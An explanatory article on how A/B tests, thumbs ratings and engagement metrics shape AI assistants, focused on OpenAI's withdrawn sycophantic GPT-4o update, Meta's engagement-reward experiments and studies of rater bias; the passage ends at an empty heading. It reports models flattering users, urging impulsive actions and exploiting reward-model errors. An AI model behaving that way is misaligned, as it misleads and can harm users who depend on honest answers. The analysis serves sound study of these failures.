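# Short-term metrics and A/B testing in AI product development

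## How do A/B tests and user ratings decide what an AI product becomes?

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Search engines, social networks and online shops have long used such tests to decide which layout, ranking formula or price to keep. Companies that run AI assistants now use them to choose between versions of a model. The versions may differ in tone, response length or skill, and the company tracks for a few days whether users press the thumbs-up button, how much they write and whether they come back the next day. Some companies also train their models on these reactions, so users' quick responses can influence an assistant both during development and when managers decide whether to release it.

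### From random assignment to a launch decision

An A/B test estimates a treatment effect, the difference in an outcome caused by giving users one version rather than the other. If Y(1) is the number of days a user would open the assistant next week with the new model, and Y(0) is the number with the old one, her treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because she gets only one of the models. *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) starts from this problem. A company can still estimate the average effect over all users by subtracting the mean outcome in the group with the old model from the mean in the group with the new one.

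That subtraction is fair only if the two groups would have behaved alike under the same model. A company that gave the new model to everyone and compared this month with last month would mix the model's effect with the effects of school holidays, press coverage and rivals' launches. If it let people opt in, the group with the new model would be full of enthusiasts. Assigning people by coin toss avoids both problems, because the two groups have about the same mix of users, such as students and programmers, and are measured over the same week. According to *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), this balance means that only the product change or random noise can explain a difference between the groups.

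In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement rose over the period, but the researchers concede that the model updates do not explain all of the increase. Only the randomized comparisons separate the models' effect from other causes.

*Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) explains that large technology companies run hundreds or thousands of tests at once, each with millions of users. The system that assigns users to versions therefore has to be fast, and it has to give returning users the same version as before. Assignments also have to be independent across tests. Otherwise the people with the new model might also be the people with a new home screen, and nobody could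 tell the two effects apart.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Meta randomly gave users of its Meta AI chatbot one of three models and counted how often they left a heart-shaped "Love" reaction on an answer. The baseline model received about 1,000 hearts per million answers, and the most heavily modified model received 1,280. The estimated treatment effect is 280 extra hearts per million answers, a 28% increase. Two groups would differ a little by luck even if both had the same model, so the analyst calculates a standard error (about 48 hearts per million here) and takes 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate to get a 95% confidence interval. That interval is 187 to 374 extra hearts, which is well above zero. A milder modification gained 97 hearts per million, with an interval of 7 to 187, which is only just above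 zero.

The calculation treats every prompt as a separate random draw, but Meta randomized users, and one user who sends many prompts and hearts every response is counted many times. The intervals should therefore probably be wider. The gain of 97 could well be indistinguishable from zero as a result, though the gain of 280 would hardly be in doubt.

Meta tests every update to the model behind its AI characters, typically by sending 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one and comparing the results after a week. Older kinds of platform run similar tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from four universities and 15 online platforms, including search, social media, streaming and travel companies. The experts said that experiments usually last three days to three months, and that a platform with over 10 million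 monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 of them a year. They also agreed that managers treat a test result as one input among several and still weigh costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

### What the tests count

Explicit feedback is a judgment that users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers side by side. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company reads as a judgment, such as copying an answer, rephrasing a question or returning the next day. Nie and colleagues, for instance, recorded whether a user continued the conversation within 10 minutes of a reply and took this as a sign that the reply was engaging. Researchers use these terms differently. Han and colleagues call the heart reaction implicit, although a user has to press and hold the message and pick the heart, which would usually count as explicit feedback.

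Retention is the share of users who come back within a stated period, and the period matters a lot. Han and colleagues count Meta AI users as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after their first day of use. Somebody who returns once on day 10 therefore counts, while somebody who returns daily for a week and then quits does not. Daily active users, the other main metric, is the number of different people who use the product on a given day. It can rise because new users arrive or because existing users return more often. An A/B test randomly assigns users from the same pool to two groups, so a difference in daily activity between the groups reflects how the version affected its users.

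The two launch metrics for Meta's characters are similar to these. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Unlike breadth, depth can fall even if nobody has cut back, because casual users who would otherwise have stayed away lower the average if the new model draws them in. When that happens, Meta's depth comparison is no longer between exactly the groups that were randomly assigned.

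### The path of a ChatGPT update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) describes how OpenAI updates ChatGPT. In the year after launching GPT-4o, then the default model, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small adjustments to the training process separately and then combine them into one candidate.

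OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model answers prompts, OpenAI rates the answers, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several scores, called reward signals, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The result depends on both the signals and their weights, so a model can get worse at something OpenAI still rewards just because another reward has grown.

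The finished candidate then goes through offline evaluations, which run it on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talk with the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", to catch what automated scores and A/B tests miss. Safety evaluations can block a launch. In May 2025 these dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, along with answers about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. If a model might be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI also tests whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company look for ways to make it fail.

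The last step is an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI judges the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describe how the company chose which versions to test for one update in April 2025. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. Only the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went to live users.

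### Reactions as reward and as launch test

Users' reactions can serve as a reward signal in training, which changes how the model answers, and as a criterion for choosing among finished candidates at launch. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and it used thumbs ratings again in the live test.

Meta's experiment with hearts shows how user ratings can shape a model. Han and colleagues took a million examples from real conversations, each labelled by whether the user had left a heart, and trained a small model to predict the probability of one. They used its predictions as a reward signal, alongside a reward for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the candidate. After about 10,000 training steps, Meta ran the three-way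 test on live users.

User reactions can change a model more as a training reward than as a launch test. The reward applies at every training step and can alter any habit of phrasing, including habits nobody thought to check, while a launch test can only accept or reject the whole model. But the launch test loses much of its value as a check when it measures the same reaction used in training. If a model trained to earn hearts gets more of them, that confirms the training worked, but not that hearts were the right target. If users favored agreeable answers, training would make the model more agreeable, and the launch test would then count that as an improvement.

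User reactions can shape a model even when they are not part of its reward. For its AI characters, Meta relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, because signals from live users remained noisy even after heavy filtering. It used predictions of whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. But Nie and colleagues say their goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement, the annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta used conversations with each deployed version to train the next. Even if each live test only selects the better version, repeating the process over many rounds changes a product substantially.

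Developers can also estimate the result of a live test offline. Han and colleagues used their heart predictor to score ten versions of the chat model, none of them trained to earn hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often live users gave hearts. They suggest using the predictor, together with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to reject bad versions before any user sees them.

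### How the practice reached AI firms

ChatGPT began as a research demonstration, and product metrics came later. Nick Turley, who now runs it, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI has since bought that company, which their article does not name. The step was controversial among researchers, who had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked why it should matter whether anybody used it. Turley's first hire after the launch was a data scientist because, as Futurism quotes him, every user gave him a different reason for loving the product.

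Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and that in October an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of December. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the attention to return visits by saying that people come back to a useful product. According to a summary of a podcast interview on the site Stellar Moments, a weak source, though, Turley ranks long-term retention above every other metric.

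In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and switches features on for chosen groups of users. MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* (2026) puts the price at $1.1 billion. OpenAI was already a customer, and in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) it credited the software with "a central role" in how it ships products. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, had spent a decade at Facebook and modelled the company on the testing tools there, including an internal platform called Deltoid, according to Business News This Week's *Amplitude Appoints Statsig Founder to Board*. The acquisition therefore brought OpenAI the social-media method of product testing and some of the people who had built it. Raji took charge of engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.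 In May 2026 the analytics firm Amplitude took over Statsig's brand and customers. OpenAI kept the team, and Amplitude's chief executive told investors that OpenAI would go on running the technology internally, MarketBeat reports.

The public record for other firms is uneven. Meta's is the most detailed because of the two papers on hearts and on AI characters. Microsoft has tested products this way for many years. *Measuring Metrics* (2016) describes how its Bing search team evaluated the metrics themselves, since teams use metrics to help decide which features to release. Microsoft now applies the same approach to AI. In *How to Evaluate LLMs* (2023), its experimentation team argued that offline evaluation suits early development but cannot establish how a change to a model helps or harms people in actual use. Microsoft has also illustrated A/B testing of an AI feature with the Copilot in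 Power Automate, a tool for automating repetitive office work.

For Google, Sigerson and colleagues cite experiments on search, advertising and video recommendations at YouTube, which Google owns. These are good evidence of the company's habits, but they don't show how it chooses a version of Gemini, its AI assistant. LeMagIT's *A/B testing : OpenAI s’empare de Statsig* reports that Statsig's website listed Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as a customer. The listing doesn't show whether Anthropic tests models or only buttons and menus, or which metrics it bases decisions on.

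### The case for testing

Without tests, people decide what to build based on opinion. *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, by Microsoft's experimentation team, describes an alternative in which leaders set goals for agreed metrics and teams test many ideas against them instead of arguing. Meta's engineers switched from one algorithm to another for the reinforcement learning stage because the second produced more engagement in A/B tests, a choice they could have debated on theoretical grounds for a long time. Tests also limit the damage from a bad idea, since most users never see it.

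Live tests also catch faults that staff and automated scores miss. On conversations from real users, the reward model preferred the answers of version 12 of Meta's character model to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, when successful versions usually scored 50% to 65%. On conversations from inside the company, the figure was only 43.7%. The live test supported the lower figure, with engagement breadth up only 0.05% and engagement depth down 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they set a ceiling of 65% on such scores for later versions, which gained engagement again.

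Meta's test could catch the fault in version 12 because the fault was a loss of engagement, which the test measured. A fault that users enjoy is much harder to catch with an A/B test. For example, the April 2025 ChatGPT update did well in its A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model flattered people.

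## What went wrong with ChatGPT's April 2025 update?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of an AI assistant passing its live test and then failing in general use. OpenAI published two accounts within a week of withdrawing the model, and the New York Times later interviewed employees. The company and the employees agree on most events but differ on how clearly staff had warned of the problem.

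### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI tried a handful of GPT-4o candidates on live users, and one, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI wrote only that the few people who had HH during the A/B test appeared to like it. It didn't give the size of the difference or the length of the test.

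Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a hands-on "vibe check". A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, or agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

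OpenAI describes a weaker warning than the employees do. It says some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery but never formally objected to it. The difference still matters because in OpenAI's version managers had only vague unease to weigh against good numbers, whereas in the employees' version somebody had already identified the fault.

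OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It expected the change to seem subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance and wrote little about it in the release notes. Complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged behaviour worse than flattery, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

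People in the A/B test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users, who may well have been different people, hated it. A test averages the responses of all its participants, including those who just press thumbs-up, while public complaints come from the few who care enough to post. People in a small test also don't see screenshots of the model giving thousands of other users the same excessive praise. The uproar therefore doesn't prove that the average user disliked HH, and OpenAI has not said that HH's ratings or return visits fell after the launch.

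### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI wrote in its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second post-mortem explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

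The user-feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, a tendency researchers have since studied in experiments. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training uses only the primary signal, the frank answer scores higher. It still does if the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and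 the thumbs signal a weight of 0.3, with 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 against 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 for the flattering answer.

Now suppose another change makes the primary signal slightly more lenient, so that it scores the flattering answer 0.65. If the primary signal were the only one, this would make no difference, because 0.65 is still well below the frank answer's 0.8. But with both changes, the flattering answer gets 0.725 and the frank answer gets 0.71, so training makes flattery more likely.

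Testing each change separately can't reveal such an interaction. Three changes give eight possible combinations, and each further change doubles that number, so a company that combines many small adjustments can't test them all. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but none of those evaluations measured sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined HH and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's account but leaves out the other changes. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory contributed, because it made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

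OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. A direct test would be to retrain HH without the thumbs signal, keep everything else the same, and compare the two models. OpenAI may have done this internally, but it reported no such comparison in either post. The thumbs signal is therefore a plausible cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

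### Why the launch checks missed it

OpenAI already knew about the risk. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its launch process. A test for sycophancy was also feasible. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already developing evaluations for it, and its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

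The live test could not detect the flattery, because people who enjoy flattery would raise its numbers. A larger test would have had more statistical power (a better chance of detecting a difference of a given size), but it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. To detect the flattery, OpenAI needed to score the answers themselves, for example by having people or another model count the sycophantic answers in a random sample from each group.

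Expert testers on OpenAI's staff had doubts about the update that they could not quantify, while its evaluations and A/B results were good. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The company's rules at the time made the mistake easy to make, since the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

Some people at OpenAI had earlier resisted evidence that didn't come from product metrics. In March 2025 OpenAI and MIT published research, including a month-long trial, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous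 enough. That objection may have been fair, but OpenAI didn't have similar doubts about what a thumbs-up meant. The company set the break reminders aside for months.

### The March version and the limits of the case

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, and described it as more balanced. GG was also sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those updates included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

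OpenAI says the April update introduced the additional thumbs reward, so GG presumably became sycophantic without it. If so, some other part of OpenAI's training must also have encouraged sycophancy. User ratings may still have played a role, because OpenAI described thumbs feedback in its first post-mortem as a regular part of how it teaches its models. The April update may have increased OpenAI's existing use of that feedback.

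This one case is enough to show that a model can win a live test on user preference and daily return visits and still fail to meet its maker's own published standards. It also shows that a large AI company was willing to give those metrics more weight than its specialists' doubts.

A single scandal can't show how often this happens. The public learned about HH because its flattery was extreme enough to mock. A model only slightly more flattering than its predecessor might have won the same test and stayed in place without anyone outside OpenAI knowing. But OpenAI had released other major updates in the preceding year, and the same metrics may have worked well for most of them.

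The metrics conflicted with people's judgment of the answers. The case does not show that short-term and long-term metrics disagreed, because OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days, too soon to learn whether users would have tired of the flattery and left or grown attached and stayed. OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback", but HH might have done just as well in a longer A/B test that counted only return visits.

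The episode also provides little evidence about harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for less than a week, so it can't explain conversations that went on through the spring and summer. GG and other versions were in use for much longer, but without a comparison group, it's impossible to tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

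### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It would act on proxy measurements or testers' impressions even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and publish each update's known limitations. In the first post-mortem, OpenAI had said it was revising how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't define that term or mention it in the second.

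Within months, OpenAI had trained a new model to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August, describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages designed to provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers to real users during early A/B tests. The chat model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

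The April test had lacked this kind of live measurement. However, OpenAI gives only the relative fall, not the share of answers that were sycophantic, and it compares GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with HH. It also doesn't say whether the scoring method used in training differed from the one used in the evaluations. If the two were similar, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well by that method.

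OpenAI then extended its launch tests to users in distress. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also added tests for mental health, meaning conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the share of answers that complied with its policies on deliberately difficult conversations:

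| Version of the fast chat model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5, 3 October 2025 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 88.3% | 94.5% |

GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, was much better than the August model but worse than the October one. OpenAI called the declines slight, but the failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% for mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% for emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep investigating. This didn't break its promise to consider behaviour as a reason to block a launch, because the promise set no threshold, but it shows that a measured decline in behaviour was not enough to stop one. The addendum contains no score for sycophancy.

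OpenAI also measured these problems in the A/B tests for GPT-5.1. The results suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance for the Instant model. Both results had low statistical confidence because bad answers were rare and the tests were fairly small. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a test with 100,000 users in each group, that would be about 150 people per group. Chance could easily produce a difference of 30, so an increase of 10%, or 15 people, would usually go unnoticed. Across 800 million weekly users, the same increase would be 120,000 people.

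By April 2026 OpenAI was testing longer conversations. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who talk with the model at length about mental health, self-harm or their attachment to it. Each message they send depends on the model's last answer. OpenAI checks every answer in these conversations, whereas its standard tests check only the final one. This partly addresses OpenAI's admission in its first post-mortem that it had not fully accounted for how interactions develop over time, although a long simulated conversation is not equivalent to months of use by a real person.

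For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that can block even internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ties these evaluations to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and act without supervision, so they shouldn't count as the personality rule for launches that OpenAI promised in 2025. The card also reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. But OpenAI publishes system cards for models it has decided to release, so they can't show how often it has held a version back because it flattered people.

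### The memos of October and December 2025

OpenAI was also trying to increase usage while it added these tests. Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to the memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5%.

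OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and defends return visits as a sign of usefulness. This is partly right, since people abandon assistants that fail them, and OpenAI could gain daily users by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate. But in the company's own tests, users were more likely to return daily to HH, the model it later withdrew for sycophancy. The answers need a separate check before anyone can read a rise in return visits as a rise in usefulness.

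A product team's goal doesn't necessarily affect how researchers train a model. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* relays a report by The Information that engagement metrics were starting to take precedence in post-training, when OpenAI shapes how a finished base model talks to users. This account is second-hand and doesn't specify which metrics were used or how much weight they had.

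The evidence about Altman's memo of 1 December is stronger. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed through its own sources that he had declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, even though this would delay other projects. Search Engine Journal explains that code red is more urgent than code orange at OpenAI.

In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote Altman as asking staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The quotation is probably accurate, since the reporters quote the memo directly, but it rests on one newspaper. Tangermann repeats it in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* but credits the Journal. Bloomberg reported that Altman did not say exactly which fixes should come first.

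Schechner and colleagues interpret the phrase as a call for more training on one-click feedback and less reliance on professional evaluators. They write that an earlier shift like this helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and significantly increased the number of daily active users shown on OpenAI's internal dashboards. By their account, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits.

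The quoted words are less specific. GPT-5 already used other kinds of user signal, because the system that chooses between its fast and slow models learns from when users switch models and which answers they prefer, as well as from measured correctness. Better use of signals could mean improving that choice, or filtering out ratings that reward flattery. But Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, where people make another on-the-spot judgment by comparing two models' answers to the same prompt and picking the one they prefer, before acting on either.

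ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Missing a weekly target doesn't show whether OpenAI reached its 5% goal for daily users.

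## What does a thumbs-up measure?

A thumbs-up records that one user approved of one answer at the moment of clicking. Whether a company can also treat it as a sign that the answer was good depends on which users bother to click and what they can know about an answer they have only just read.

### How many answers get a rating

Users rate very few answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) sampled 372 developers who had each sent more than ten requests over nine weeks to a chat assistant for programmers inside Google. They used the thumbs buttons on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of their conversations. Meta's hearts were rarer, at about 0.1% of answers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a higher rate for a web app that reviews research papers with an AI model, where users voted on about 2.5% of its comments.

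Even when few answers get a rating, many users may have rated at least once. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, and its percentages imply that only 78 of them answered the question about why they had not given feedback. If those 78 were all the people who had never used the thumbs buttons, about 85% of respondents had used them at least once. Of the 78, 27 didn't know they could give feedback, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 7 were unsure how to do it. Many of them therefore had reasons other than indifference, and a more visible button might well have led them to give feedback.

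Sparse ratings make a test imprecise. If each group in an A/B test receives 100,000 answers and rates 0.6% of them, the company has 600 ratings per group. If about 80% of those are positive, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly 4.5 percentage points. A company with hundreds of millions of users can shrink that margin by running a bigger test, but the error from hearing only from people who choose to rate will remain, because the added ratings come from the same kind of people.

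### Who rates

The share of positive ratings varies widely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79.8% of 563,612 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from October 2024 to November 2025 had a thumbs-up. In the paper-review app, 59% of votes were positive. The State of Indiana's *Ask Indiana feedback analysis* covers 94 survey replies about the state's chatbot. About 41% were positive and 46% negative, and about eight of the 94 were junk.

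More than half of the Indiana replies were at the extremes of the scale. Anthropic expects something similar in its own data, since people are more likely to rate a conversation that was notably helpful or notably bad. An answer that is slightly wrong and slightly dull may get no rating.

The approval share can rise while the answers stay the same. Suppose hobbyists and programmers each receive 5,000 answers a day from an assistant. Hobbyists like 90% of their answers and programmers like 60%. If both groups rate 1% of their answers, hobbyists give 45 thumbs-ups in 50 ratings and programmers give 30 in 50, so the approval share is 75%. The company then makes the buttons easier to reach on phones, which hobbyists use more, and hobbyists start rating 2% of their answers. They now give 90 thumbs-ups in 100 ratings while programmers still give 30 in 50, so the approval share rises to 120 out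 of 150, or 80%.

In general, if group g receives n_g answers, rates a share r_g of them and approves of a share p_g of those it rates, then:

approval share = Σ(n_g × r_g × p_g) / Σ(n_g × r_g)

Only p_g depends on how much people like the answers. Counting thumbs-ups per answer delivered, as Meta did with hearts, doesn't solve the problem. In the example, that count rises 60%, from 75 to 120 per 10,000 answers. Splitting the ratings by group would show that approval hasn't improved, because it is still 90% among hobbyists and 60% among programmers. But a company can only do this for groups it can identify.

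Random assignment doesn't remove the problem either. It makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but users decide whether to rate an answer after seeing it. If a chattier model prompts more of its satisfied users to press the button, the people who rate will differ between the two groups.

Claude's figures are hard to interpret for this reason. Its approval share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Better models could explain the rise, but software development, the most common topic, also became a smaller part of the rated conversations over that period. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer people complain about basic failures, which leaves other kinds of conversation overrepresented. Answer quality and the mix of rated conversations may therefore have changed together, and their effects can't be separated using only the monthly totals.

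### What the rater knows

A user who has just read a response knows whether it was clear, answered the question and was pleasant to read. She can often check a spreadsheet formula within a minute. But if she asked whether to confront her sister about money, she may not know for months whether the advice was good.

Even experts can misjudge an answer when they rate it. Nam and colleagues point out that developers may be satisfied with code that looks plausible but is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand. The researchers consider this a basic problem for any evaluation that relies on feedback. The problem is worse when nobody can check the answer, because raters then have little to judge by except how it sounds and whether it matches their views.

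### Agreement and tone

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people rate advice that takes their side. It first measured how often 11 leading models give such advice, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

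The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dilemma taken from the forum and read an answer that either endorsed what they had done or said they were at fault. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that responded in one of these two ways. All participants then rated the answer and themselves on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the effect of endorsement in points on those scales.

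| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the endorsing model more, and some described it as "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who read the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the endorsing one.

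The first experiment also tested tone separately from agreement, with some answers warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Agreement affected both rated quality and the wish to return, but tone had no significant effect on either. Making an assistant less warm without changing its judgments would therefore probably not remove the bias from its ratings.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. The texts were the same, but participants who were told a person wrote them rated their quality 0.64 points higher. So a quality rating partly reflects what the rater believes about the author. This should matter little in an A/B test, where both groups think they are using the same assistant, but it could distort comparisons between brands.

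None of the experiments compared accurate and inaccurate answers that participants could check. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum's verdict stood in for the correct answer, but participants didn't know the verdict. The real conflicts had no outside verdict. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case a weaker urge to apologise would not be a mistake. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the imagined dilemmas, where the effects were larger.

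The study also compared only endorsing and disapproving answers. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as mild endorsement. Part of the gap in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. Adding a third group, whose chatbot had no instructions to agree or disagree, could help separate the two. The two-way comparison is still useful to developers because the endorsing model in the live chat took the user's side about as often as commercial assistants do. The result suggests that moving from current behaviour to open disagreement would lower rated quality by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale.

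Every participant had to give a rating, so these results don't have the selection bias that affects ratings from a thumbs button. They also measure what people said about returning, not whether they returned.

### Thumbs ratings of real Claude conversations

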